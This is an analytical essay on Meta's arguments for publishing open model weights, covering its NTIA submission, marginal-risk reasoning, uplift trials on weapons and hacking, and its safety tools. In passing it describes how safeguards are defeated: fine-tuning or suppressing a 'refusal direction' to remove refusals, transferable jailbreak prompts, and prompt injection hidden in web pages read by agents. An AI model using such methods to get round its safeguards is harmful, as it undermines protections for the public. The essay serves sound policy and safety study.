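One source Meta cited against closed models weakens its argument. Zou and colleagues had found prompts that defeat safeguards, and their attacks carried over from open models to closed ones. NTIA also noted that attackers can experiment freely on an open model and then use what they learn against a closed one that shares some of its properties. So some of the failures Meta counted against closed models are partly a consequence of publishing weights.

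Meta also described the person who removes safeguards from an open model as "a sophisticated and resourced developer". But removing the refusals had cost a few hundred dollars in experiments the previous autumn, which suggests otherwise.

The claim that similar weights will appear anyway depends on timing. Meta pointed to Llama 2's lead over GPT-3 and to foreign developers' claims that their models matched or beat American ones, and it saw no reason to doubt that open models would go on to match and exceed closed ones. NTIA had asked how long it usually takes for an open model to match a closed one. Meta answered that nobody could generally estimate this, citing factors such as the skill of the developers using a model and the complexity of their applications. Those factors affect how fast customers build products, which NTIA hadn't asked about.

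NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* sets Meta's answer beside those of commenters who did give estimates. The Center for AI Policy put the lag at about a year and a half, and Unlearn.AI put it at six months to a year. Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, said an open model took about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2, while Llama 2 took eight months to approach GPT-3.5 and Falcon, a model from Abu Dhabi, took ten.

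Stability AI's figures partly support Meta's argument, since they suggest that a comparable open model would have appeared only two months later without Llama 2. But Llama 2 was still far behind GPT-3.5 Turbo on general tests, so eight months is a generous count. The argument also leaves out Meta's own part in making weights available, and critics later attacked this reasoning as circular.

Meta is right that keeping a model closed does not guarantee that it is safe, and a badly guarded closed model could do more harm than a weak open one. But a company deciding whether to publish a particular model's weights is choosing between releasing that model openly and releasing it through an API. Leaks, jailbreaks and rival models reduce the API's advantage, but Meta does not show that they remove it. Meta went further and called open models in general "a safer option", based on the claim that a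 large community finds and fixes flaws, which is separate from the marginal-risk argument.

### What Meta left out

The last column is a reading of Meta's passage on phishing by the criteria that Kapoor and colleagues had applied to Hazell.

| Step | Hazell's study, as Kapoor and colleagues scored it | Meta's passage on phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear | Partial: phishing emails, but no particular kind of attacker |
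| Existing risk | Partial | Partial: phishing is old, but no figures for its scale or cost |
| Existing defences | Missing | Partial: some security measures, but nothing on how well they work |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Missing | Missing: a claim that the risk need not rise, without a measurement |
| Ease of defence | Partial | Partial: detection by language models and stronger logins, without a test against new attacks |
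| Uncertainty and assumptions | Missing | Missing |

On this reading, Meta's case was slightly fuller than Hazell's but also lacked the central element, evidence of how much phishing there would be with language models. Meta had evidence only that phishing existed before them.

Meta gave no measurement for other dangers either. It again mentioned its weapons tests on Llama 2 but still did not include the results. It also mentioned a Las Vegas event where more than 2,500 hackers had probed models from several companies, but did not report what they found in Llama 2. Meta had engaged outside specialists for future models, particularly on chemical and biological risks.

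Meta opposed compulsory measurements, arguing that researchers did not yet agree on how to test for such risks, and that if the government mandated particular tests too early, companies would have to rely on unreliable ones that soon went out of date. This is a fair objection to a legal requirement, but it does not explain why a company that recommends marginal-risk analysis published no comparison of its own, however rough.

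OpenAI later showed that a rough comparison is possible. Before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how much biological and cyber risk the release would add. They reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that the marginal risk was small, but called their estimate noisy. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and they lacked the resources to give every rival model the same adversarial training as their own. Outsiders can use these details to challenge the estimate, whereas Meta's submission contained no estimate.

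### The models Meta held back

Meta said that it decided case by case whether to release a model openly, and that it had sometimes judged the risks too high. One example was Audiobox, which generates speech and other sounds. Meta published a demonstration and a research paper but gave only a small group of researchers access to the model, because people could use it to impersonate someone's voice. It also withheld a model that decodes images from brain activity, and gave no reason.

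Audiobox is hard to reconcile with the argument about phishing. Swindlers impersonated people over the telephone long before AI, and these calls also do harm only when the victim believes the caller, so by the same logic Audiobox would not necessarily add any risk. Meta probably treated the two differently because cloning a particular person's voice had been difficult, while almost anyone could already write a deceptive email. That is a sensible judgement about marginal risk, but it depends on how much easier a model makes the crime, which Meta did not consider for language models and personalised emails.

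For some "highly advanced and novel" models, Meta suggested releasing them to researchers first, so that they could understand and reduce the risks. It gave LLaMA as an example of this approach. But the leak had ended LLaMA's restricted stage almost as soon as it began, and a staged release gives a developer time only if every recipient keeps the weights secret.

Meta also gave business reasons for withholding models. It cited an estimate that training the next generation of language models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and said that a company might not want to give away something so expensive. Meta's competitors might withhold their models for the same reason, which counts against the claim that equivalent weights will always appear.

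### What other organisations told NTIA

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, developed the point about cost in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). Withers predicted that open models might fall further behind the frontier because of the expense, and also because the leading companies were publishing less about their methods, good training data was becoming scarce, and closed models were getting cheaper to use. Withers cited Mistral AI, which had published the weights of its earlier flagship models but offered Mistral Large only through online services.

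This forecast was wrong, at least as a general trend, because the lag has shrunk from well over a year to about four months. Meta declined to give a number, but its expectation that open and closed models would converge was closer to what happened.

Other parts of Withers's case do not depend on the lag. Withers pointed out that fine-tuning can add abilities to a published model as well as remove its safeguards. A state with a private collection of software exploits, for example, could use it to make a general model better at hacking. Testing the model at release would not reveal this, so an assessor who compares the original version with a search engine or a rival's model could underestimate the marginal risk.

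Withers also argued that countries with weaker models benefit most from downloading stronger ones, and that Chinese companies could obtain models that American restrictions on chip exports were meant to make hard to train. Withers did not recommend a ban, but suggested that one attractive strategy was to encourage the spread of American models that were level with Chinese ones or slightly ahead, and discourage the spread of the most advanced ones. That amounts to a marginal-risk test with Chinese models as the baseline. Withers conceded that the effect of any one release fades once somebody publishes stronger weights.

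The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit that campaigns for civil liberties, was much closer to Meta. CDT (2024) expected open models to have substantial benefits and warned the government against broad rules based on speculative risks. Such rules might also conflict with the constitutional protection of free speech. But CDT was more cautious than Meta about marginal risk and called for more rigorous research. Besides closed models and the internet, it wanted a third baseline of smaller models that carry similar risks and whose spread would be much harder to control. Two of CDT's staff had helped write the six-step paper, so its support for the method was not independent.

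Companies that build or distribute open models agreed with the general approach. GitHub told NTIA that the evidence did not justify restrictions, and the software company Databricks wanted to allow open weights even for the most advanced models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies threats such as pandemics, also cited Kapoor and colleagues on the importance of comparing open models with earlier technology. Commenters could agree on the method and still disagree about policy, because the method does not determine the findings in advance.

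### NTIA's verdict

NTIA defined marginal risk relative to closed models, other technologies and weights already in circulation, and it applied the same comparison to benefits. It did this to avoid rules that are stricter for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. The comparison with weights already in circulation mattered mainly for decisions about restricting release, because a restriction does little about models that people have already downloaded.

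On weapons, NTIA found that no current model, open or closed, gave people an advantage over the information available on the internet. It thought this could change with models that were better at multi-step reasoning or trained on specialised data. Even then, producing the material in a laboratory might be harder than getting the information. On cyber attacks, the marginal risk was unclear. NTIA said that Llama 2 might have helped attackers download other people's login details, but that hackers could already get capable tools for free.

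The clearest harm fell outside the report's formal scope. People were already using open models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, and Kapoor and colleagues had judged the marginal risk of such images of adults considerable. But the executive order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The image generators used for this were smaller, so restrictions on large language models would not have affected them.

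NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, partly because a ban would prevent researchers from collecting the missing evidence. Meta had asked for minimal restrictions and in practice got what it wanted. But NTIA did not endorse Meta's view that open models are generally safer. It said it could not tell whether their marginal risks exceeded their marginal benefits.

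NTIA proposed that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds agreed in advance, and act if the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits. Officials would test the strongest closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to acquire similar abilities within months or years. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway", because rules on open weights work best before anyone has published a model with the dangerous ability. Meta had said that nobody could generally estimate how long the delay would be.

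An appendix gives an example for weapons, using a grid. One axis is how much training a person would need to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate to no special education. The other is how hard the materials are to get, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If somebody with a doctorate still needs a heavily regulated supplier, the government does nothing. If a master's degree is enough and a specialist supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions, the government considers limiting access to the models or the materials. Unlike a comparison of test scores, the grid allows for the possibility that controlling chemicals works better than controlling weights.

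Someone would have to run the tests and keep the grid up to date. NTIA admitted that the US government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. In the meantime, developers who wanted to publish weights would keep judging the risk themselves.

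## July 2024: the case for Llama 3.1 405B, and trials against internet access

On 23 July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B and presented the model as a rival to the best closed ones. This weakened one of its earlier defences, that its models were not very capable. A year before, Clegg had dismissed them as rather stupid, and anyone who wanted a much better model could buy access to GPT-4. Meta now had to explain why it was safe to release the weights of a model that it ranked among the strongest in the world.

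### Comparing the model with its rivals

Meta ranked Llama 3.1 405B slightly too high, since GPT-4o still did better on general tests, but the gap was small. That gap mattered less to a criminal than the fact that OpenAI could monitor the use of its model and Meta could not.

The comparison with other open models was less favorable to Meta. In April 2024, while the 405B model was still in training, Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg* that nothing like the larger Llama 3 models existed in open source, and called the improvement "a big step function". He was thinking of what developers could build. But if the baseline is existing open models, a big improvement in what anyone can download is also a reason to expect a higher marginal risk.

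Meta's security researchers compared the new model with rivals on some tasks. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), several models tried to trick a victim, played by another language model, into compromising their own security. Four people graded a small sample of the conversations on a five-point scale, giving OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo an average of 2.90, Llama 3.1 405B 2.62 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. An automated judge scored 250 conversations per model and found both GPT-4 Turbo and Qwen 2, an open Chinese model, significantly more successful than Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers concluded that Llama was unlikely to present a greater risk than the alternatives already available.

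This was a marginal-risk comparison, which Meta's submission to NTIA had lacked. It supports Meta's case because scammers could already download Qwen 2. But it is rough, because simulated victims may not behave like people and the human graders saw only ten conversations per model.

On another task, exploiting flaws in small practice programs, Llama 3.1 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by more than a fifth. Wan and colleagues called this incremental progress, not a breakthrough, which is plausible for such simple programs. Still, Meta could not say that its model was weaker than its rivals at every task an attacker might want it for.

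### The search engine as the starting point

Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day of the release. He divided the dangers of AI into unintentional harm, such as bad medical advice or a system that escapes its makers' control, and intentional harm by people who misuse a model. He thought openness reduced unintentional harm because outsiders could inspect the models.

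Models learn from what is already on the internet, so he proposed judging their risk of intentional harm first by whether they could "facilitate more harm" than the results of a quick web search, according to Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*.

The essay's test improves on the reply Zuckerberg gave Harris at the Senate forum. He argued then that the information was available online, whereas the test concerns how much harm people can do with it. The test is also strict, because a model that helps people no more than a search engine does also adds nothing to what they can do with stronger tools.

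Zuckerberg's reason for expecting models to pass is weaker. A chemistry teacher may know only what is in published books and still be far more useful to a pupil than a library, because the teacher can choose what matters, explain it and notice mistakes. Knowing the source of a model's training data doesn't settle whether it can do the same. Platformer had a similar reservation, and found the argument sound enough "today", while models could do little more than repeat what they had read.

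Zuckerberg also wrote that individuals might one day use models to create entirely new harms from public information, but that larger actors could then use their own AI to check smaller ones. He argued that keeping American models closed would not help against China, because its spies could steal the weights. Both arguments are reasons to publish even if a model gives attackers more help than search does, so the essay contains no finding about misuse that would clearly have led Meta to withhold a model.

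### What would have ended open release

In April, Zuckerberg had seemed more willing to stop releasing models openly. He told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and releasing it seemed irresponsible.

Patel asked for an example. Zuckerberg said it was hard to give one in the abstract, because any product can do harm and the concern is harm the company cannot mitigate. He compared this with social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect it.

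The comparison does not hold for published weights, because Meta can delete a Facebook post but cannot intervene in a copy of Llama on somebody else's computer. Patel raised this problem, saying that anyone can remove safeguards that Meta adds through fine-tuning. He imagined a model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. "That's true," Zuckerberg replied, and accepted that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the safeguards. He said he worried more about a single untrustworthy government or company having far stronger AI than everyone else. Later he said Meta could try to leave certain knowledge out of the training data, and conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody had AI strong enough to counter them.

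If one takes Zuckerberg's criterion literally, refusals hardly count as mitigation for an open model, at least against people who know how to remove them. The remaining mitigations are withholding training data and strengthening defences outside the model, such as disease surveillance. A qualitative change would then be any ability that is dangerous in a model without refusals and that those measures cannot contain.

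Patel's laboratory tutor is the obvious candidate for a limit, because a model that corrects someone's practical work does something a search engine cannot. Gopal and colleagues had proposed a similar limit the previous autumn. Zuckerberg neither accepted nor rejected Patel's example.

Patel also said he wished Meta would write down in advance which findings would rule out a release, as other laboratories had done. Zuckerberg called that a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta focused on present harms such as fraud and violence. He guessed that these would remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. Three months later, Meta released its strongest model without a published threshold. A large uplift in a trial would have been a natural reason to withhold the model, but nobody outside the company knew how large the uplift had to be.

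### Meta's two trials

This time Meta tested the search baseline on people. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper on the new models, describes two trials, one on planning chemical and biological attacks and the other on hacking.

In the weapons trial, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had no formal training in a relevant field, and others had some training and practical experience. The control teams could use only the internet. The other teams also had Llama 3, with aids including web search, calculation tools and hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored every plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy and chance of success, and a structured procedure helped reduce differences between their judgements.

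The researchers found no significant uplift from Llama 3. This held for all teams together, for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter models separately, and for chemical and biological scenarios separately. They concluded that releasing the models had a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

The design suits the question in Zuckerberg's essay because the control group could use a search engine and the aids gave Llama 3 a fair chance to be useful. But a statistically significant result is one that would be unlikely, usually less than 5% likely, if there were no real effect. Whether a trial finds one depends on the number of participants as well as on how much the model helps.

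Meta's researchers wrote that they had done a power analysis, which calculates how large a sample must be to detect an effect of a given size, and that their sample was sufficient. They gave neither the number of teams nor the size of effect they wanted to detect. A trial with 10 teams in each group would reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.25 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between teams). With 50 teams in each group, it would detect differences of about 0.56 standard deviations. The smaller trial could miss a substantial improvement that the larger one would probably catch, and a reader can't tell which of the two Meta's resembled. The separate results for each model and type of weapon add little reassurance, because each rests on fewer teams than the overall result.

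In describing the trial, the researchers also did not report whether the version of Llama 3 that the teams used still refused dangerous requests. If it did, the result is weaker evidence of what people could do with a copy altered to remove those refusals.

Wan and colleagues described the hacking trial in more detail. Sixty-two Meta employees volunteered, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that expertise. Each had an hour to attack a practice system using only the internet, then an hour to attack a different system of similar difficulty using both the internet and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack each person completed and how long they took.

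The novices completed 22% more phases with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and were slightly faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either challenge.

A trial of this size can easily miss an improvement like the novices', as an invented example shows. Suppose novices complete two phases on average without the model, and the change from one hour to the next varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 phases. The standard error, which measures how far the average change might be off by chance, is then 1.5 divided by the square root of 31, or about 0.27 phases. A trial has roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error, which here is about 0.75 phases, or a 38% improvement. If the model really helped novices complete 22% more phases, the trial would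 miss this more often than not.

Wan and colleagues acknowledged that "only large effect sizes can be detected" with their design, yet they called the uplift for novices and experts negligible, which is a stronger claim than their data support. A 22% improvement would be useful to a criminal, and the trial can't distinguish it from no improvement.

Everyone worked the first hour without the model and the second hour with it, so practice may explain some of what the novices gained. If half of the volunteers had started with the model, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of Llama 3. Other factors may have hidden a benefit. Some people ran short of time because the second hour overlapped with their meetings, and some hesitated to interrupt the model's long answers because they wanted the observers to have the complete output.

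The trial also doesn't show how much the model would help someone who knows less, since even the novices were technical staff at a large software company.

### The RAND and OpenAI trials

Two earlier trials had compared chatbots with the internet. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reported RAND's experiment with 15 teams, most of which had three members. The researchers asked each team to plan a biological attack in one of four imaginary roles, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Four teams had only the internet, and the other 11 also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours, compared with six hours in Meta's trial.

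Four biologists and four security specialists rated each plan from 1 to 9 on whether the biology would work and whether the operation would. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, which a single very low rating pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. A plan rated 9 for biology and 1 for operations scores 3 instead of 5.

The researchers found no statistically significant difference between plans written with a model and plans written without one. Some of the models' answers were troubling but generally repeated what was available on the internet. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack.

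They acknowledged that the members' backgrounds and approaches probably affected the plans much more than access to a model did. Four control teams are too few to average out such differences. If the scores of comparable teams had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then by the same rule of thumb the trial could reliably detect only an improvement of about 2.5 points or more on a scale from 1 to 9. Having eight specialists score each plan makes the scores more reliable, but doesn't make up for the small number of teams.

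OpenAI ran its trial with 100 people who worked alone, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. They looked for information needed for a specified kind of biological misuse, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift", as Walsh reported, and did not find it statistically significant.

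According to Walsh, critics disputed a correction that OpenAI used to reach this result. Researchers who make many comparisons will find some "significant" results by chance. With ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To prevent false alarms, researchers often require stronger evidence for each comparison, but this makes them more likely to miss real effects.

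Whether a false alarm or a missed effect is worse depends on the decision. A drug company that tests ten useless pills should not be able to sell the one that looked good by luck. In a safety trial, a false alarm may delay a release, while a missed effect can lead to the release of a dangerous model. Missing an effect is worse if the weights are public, because the developer cannot take them back.

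Walsh pointed out that OpenAI's trial might also overstate the danger, since it measured access to information and not the ability to make anything. The same is true of the RAND trial and Meta's trial on weapons, both of which ended with a written plan.

### Novices with the models of 2025

In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial with novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group had only the internet, with chatbots blocked. The other also had the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests. The second group's access is therefore a reasonable stand-in for access to an open-weight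 model whose safeguards someone has removed.

Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that represent the main skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus, gave no instruction beyond safety training, and assessed the results without knowing which group each person was in. They had decided in advance that the main measure would be success at all three core tasks.

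Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but none of these differences was significant either. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

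The tasks were harder than the trial's designers expected, which reduced its statistical power. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Still, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, so the result surprised people who had expected AI to help a great deal.

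It also supports Meta's 2024 decision better than Meta's own trials do. The 2025 models were considerably stronger than Llama 3.1 405B, and if they did not help novices much in the laboratory, the older model probably would not have either.

Results on knowledge tasks were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards, which supports Meta's point that safeguards on closed models can fail.

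The comparison with experts favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Ten people did all the multiple-choice and written tasks, alternating between using AI and not using it, and a few participants found questions from two of the tests online. But these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of an improvement this large. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people with more practice might have gained more.

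Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so stronger AI cannot explain why one found a large effect and the other found none. One reason is that answering a question correctly is easier than doing laboratory work. People who have never worked in a laboratory lack tacit knowledge, practical know-how that comes from experience and is hard to write down.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the laboratory trial's records. One task began with choosing materials from a list, which required no manual skill. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with choosing correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks and found that only 29 had gone on to use a choice and method that could have worked. Twelve (41%) of them succeeded, although those 29 may have been more able than the rest.

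The models had often given wrong advice, and according to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect, although people with better advice might still get stuck in the laboratory. This possibility weakens the hope that inexperience will keep preventing misuse. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warned against relying on that hope, arguing that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

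There is less evidence on human hackers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) studied how far AI agents could bring a novice towards the level of people who had attempted a national hacking challenge, and reported that the agents made it easier to get started. It didn't compare a group that had AI with one that had only the internet, so it can't replace a repeat of Meta's trial with a newer model.

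### No effect and no detected effect

The trials asked similar questions but differed greatly in size and in what they measured:

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Mouton and colleagues) | 15 teams | Attack plans, over seven weeks | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | 100 people | Finding information | At most a mild uplift, not significant |
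| Meta, weapons (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | Teams of two, number not given | Attack plans, in six hours | No significant difference |
| Meta, hacking (Wan and colleagues) | 62 people | Practice attacks, an hour each | Novices 22% more phases, experts 6% fewer; neither significant |
| Active Site (Hong and colleagues) | 153 people | Laboratory work, over eight weeks | 5.2% succeeded, against 6.6%; not significant |
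| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |

"No significant uplift" means that researchers did not find an effect they could distinguish from chance. To show that there is no important effect, they have to decide how much uplift would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Hong and colleagues published enough to attempt this. Their estimate for the three core tasks is compatible with anything from a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.62 times that rate. At the upper end, AI would raise success from 6.6% to about 17%.

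METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, published reflections by a researcher who helped run the trial. He gave 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find and that would inform biosecurity decisions. By that standard, the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory, though it can't rule out a moderate one. Meta published no such range for its weapons trial, so its result does not show how large an uplift that trial could rule out.

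How much uplift would matter also depends on what happens outside the trial, because an attacker needs more than success in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters considered a future repeat of the laboratory trial. They predicted that a fivefold uplift would go with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A doubled chance of a pandemic would still be an enormous harm, and some increases too small for any of these trials to detect would also matter.

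Another limit is that trials recruit volunteers who will accept an hourly wage and stop when the study ends, while the people who cause disasters may be unusually determined or already trained. A trial of novices provides little evidence about how much a model helps an expert team.

A trial also measures only how people use a model at the time. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs of experiments. People may learn to use a model better, and programmers may build tools around it, even if the weights stay the same. The METR researcher therefore proposed running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests for the releases in between. He said this works only if developers can reverse their decisions to some extent, for instance by strengthening a closed model's safeguards after a worrying result. A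 developer that publishes weights needs its results before release, and the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run.

The baseline has also changed since Zuckerberg wrote his essay. To create an internet-only group, Hong and colleagues had to block chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and Zhang and colleagues had their control group avoid Google's summaries too. Nobody planning an attack would work under those restrictions. A comparison with the internet alone still measures what AI adds to the tools people had before chatbots, but it no longer reflects the options an attacker has.

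The comparison with internet access has also become a hard test to pass. If novices answer biology questions four times as accurately with 2025 models, a company can't claim that a comparable model adds nothing to a search engine, at least for knowledge. It would have to show that its model adds little to models people can already use. Meta's trials could not have shown this for Llama 3.1 405B, because no group used a rival model.

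## The claim that open weights improve scrutiny and defence

Uplift trials measure only how much a model helps attackers. Since 2023 Meta has also argued that publishing weights makes AI safer, because outsiders can inspect the models and defenders can use them. If so, a release could help some criminals and still reduce harm overall. In October 2026 Meta again said that open models help safety work advance.

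Meta's statements usually run together four separate mechanisms:

- Scrutiny: more people examine a model, so somebody finds its flaws sooner.
- Repair: fixes for those flaws spread to the people who use the model.
- Equal tools: defenders can use the same models as attackers.
- Computing power: governments and large companies run similar models on far more hardware, so they can hold back attackers who have little of it.

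### Scrutiny

Scrutiny reduces harm only if outsiders find flaws that the developer missed and report them to someone who can act. Open weights help most with finding flaws. Anyone with an account can try to trick a closed model with prompts, and Meta told NTIA that this kind of hostile testing needs no more access than an ordinary user has. With the weights, researchers can also study the model's internal calculations, alter them and see what changes.

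Some important safety research depended on access to model weights. Zou and colleagues ran an automated search on Vicuna, a version of the first LLaMA, and found prompts that defeated the safeguards of closed models. At each step, the search estimated which change of wording would bring Vicuna closer to complying, and that estimate requires the weights. The makers of closed models learned about a weakness in their own products from work on an open one.

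In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, including versions of Llama. They found that a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether a model refused. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The experiment required access to the models' internal activity, which an ordinary chat interface does not provide.

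The examples Meta gave NTIA are less convincing. Researchers had tricked Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 2 into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant. Another team showed that models can miss a forbidden word if the user draws it in keyboard characters. Both attacks work through conversation, and the second team also tested closed models, so neither example shows that anyone needed the weights. Meta's better example was watermarking, which marks a model's text so that software can recognise it later. Researchers at the University of Maryland had made progress on it using OPT, a language model Meta released in 2022.

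The weakness in this claim is that people can also misuse what they discover. Arditi and colleagues' result helps developers understand why refusals are fragile, but it also lets anyone with a copy of the weights remove refusals with little compute.

Scrutiny also doesn't always require publication. Meta quoted a complaint by Seger, Dreksler and colleagues that safety researchers often lack access to large, advanced models. This supports giving researchers access, and their paper also examined other ways to get the benefits of openness. Meta tried one of these with LLaMA, granting access by application, until the weights leaked. But a company that chooses its own examiners can choose friendly ones, and a student with an unusual idea may never get through the application. Publishing the weights removes this selection, which is the strongest reason to think that public access finds more flaws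 than selected access does.

### Repair

A fix reduces harm only if the developer produces it and the people whose copies cause the harm install it. Meta admitted that it cannot patch an open model. It told NTIA that developers had sent it dozens of bug reports, requests and improvements since the release of Llama 2, and that it had used them in its next models and in security tools that developers can add to their own systems.

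A patch replaces the faulty program on the machine where it runs, but a successor model is a separate download that leaves existing copies of the old model in place. Whether this matters depends on whom the flaw hurts. If a Llama model gives wrong drug doses, the hospital that uses it wants a better version and will probably switch. If the model helps people write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), the extortionists would have to switch, and they can keep the old copy for as long as it is useful to them.

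People who deliberately misuse a model may eventually want its successor because it is more capable, but the successor's safeguards then have to survive the same cheap fine-tuning that defeated the old ones. Releasing a repaired model can therefore address what Zuckerberg calls unintentional harm, but it does very little about deliberate misuse.

Repairing a flaw in released weights is slow even for honest users. Meta explained that a fix to a model's code works for everyone who runs it, while a fix to the weights often needs tailoring or another round of training. Refusals are part of the weights, so repairs to them face the same difficulty. A company that has adapted Llama to its own business must also repeat that work on the new model before the company benefits from the repair.

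### The comparison with open-source software

Meta supports both claims by comparing its models with open-source software, whose code anyone may read and improve. Meta told NTIA that open source had become the gold standard in cybersecurity and encryption. It said that software companies once tried to stop researchers from publishing vulnerabilities, and that publication eventually pushed the companies to make safer products. It also pointed to American export controls on encryption in early web browsers, which the government later relaxed.

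Meta credited the open-source community with identifying and fixing four famous vulnerabilities: Heartbleed, Shellshock, Spectre and Meltdown. These cases are a good argument against keeping flaws secret, but weaker evidence that openness finds them quickly. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL, the encryption software behind much of the web, for about two years before anyone reported it. Shellshock was in Bash, a standard tool on many servers, for about 25 years. Anybody could have read the code of either program during that time. Outside researchers found Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in processors, even though processor makers keep their designs private.

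Models also differ from programs in ways that weaken the comparison. A programmer can read a line of code and notice that it fails to check the length of a message. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, so people examine a model mostly by testing how it behaves. Outsiders could learn more from the training data, but Meta does not publish it with its models, partly because it may contain personal information.

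The bigger difference is that when somebody misuses a model, the dangerous copy belongs to the attacker. A website could protect itself from Heartbleed by fixing its own copy of the software, however many criminals knew about the flaw. Encryption also mainly protects whoever uses it, while attackers can use a language model as readily as defenders can. The software comparison fits best when a flaw in a model endangers the model's own users.

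### The tools Meta gives away

Meta also publishes tools that protect applications built on its models. One of them, Llama Guard, is a small model that judges whether a user's request or a chatbot's answer is harmful. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the first version, scored filters on how much harmful text they caught and how often the text they flagged was harmful, with 1 as a perfect score. On requests sorted by Meta's own categories of harm, Llama Guard scored 0.95 and OpenAI's filter 0.76. On messages that real users had sent to a chatbot, a test set it had not been designed for, Llama Guard's score fell to 0.63 and OpenAI's to 0.59.

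LlamaFirewall protects AI agents, which carry out tasks such as reading email or booking travel. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that the agent will read, which is known as prompt injection. In *LlamaFirewall* (2025), Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues at Meta reported that, in a simulated test, these attacks succeeded about 18% of the time without LlamaFirewall and less than 2% of the time with it. Agents also completed fewer of their ordinary tasks with it, 43% instead of 48%.

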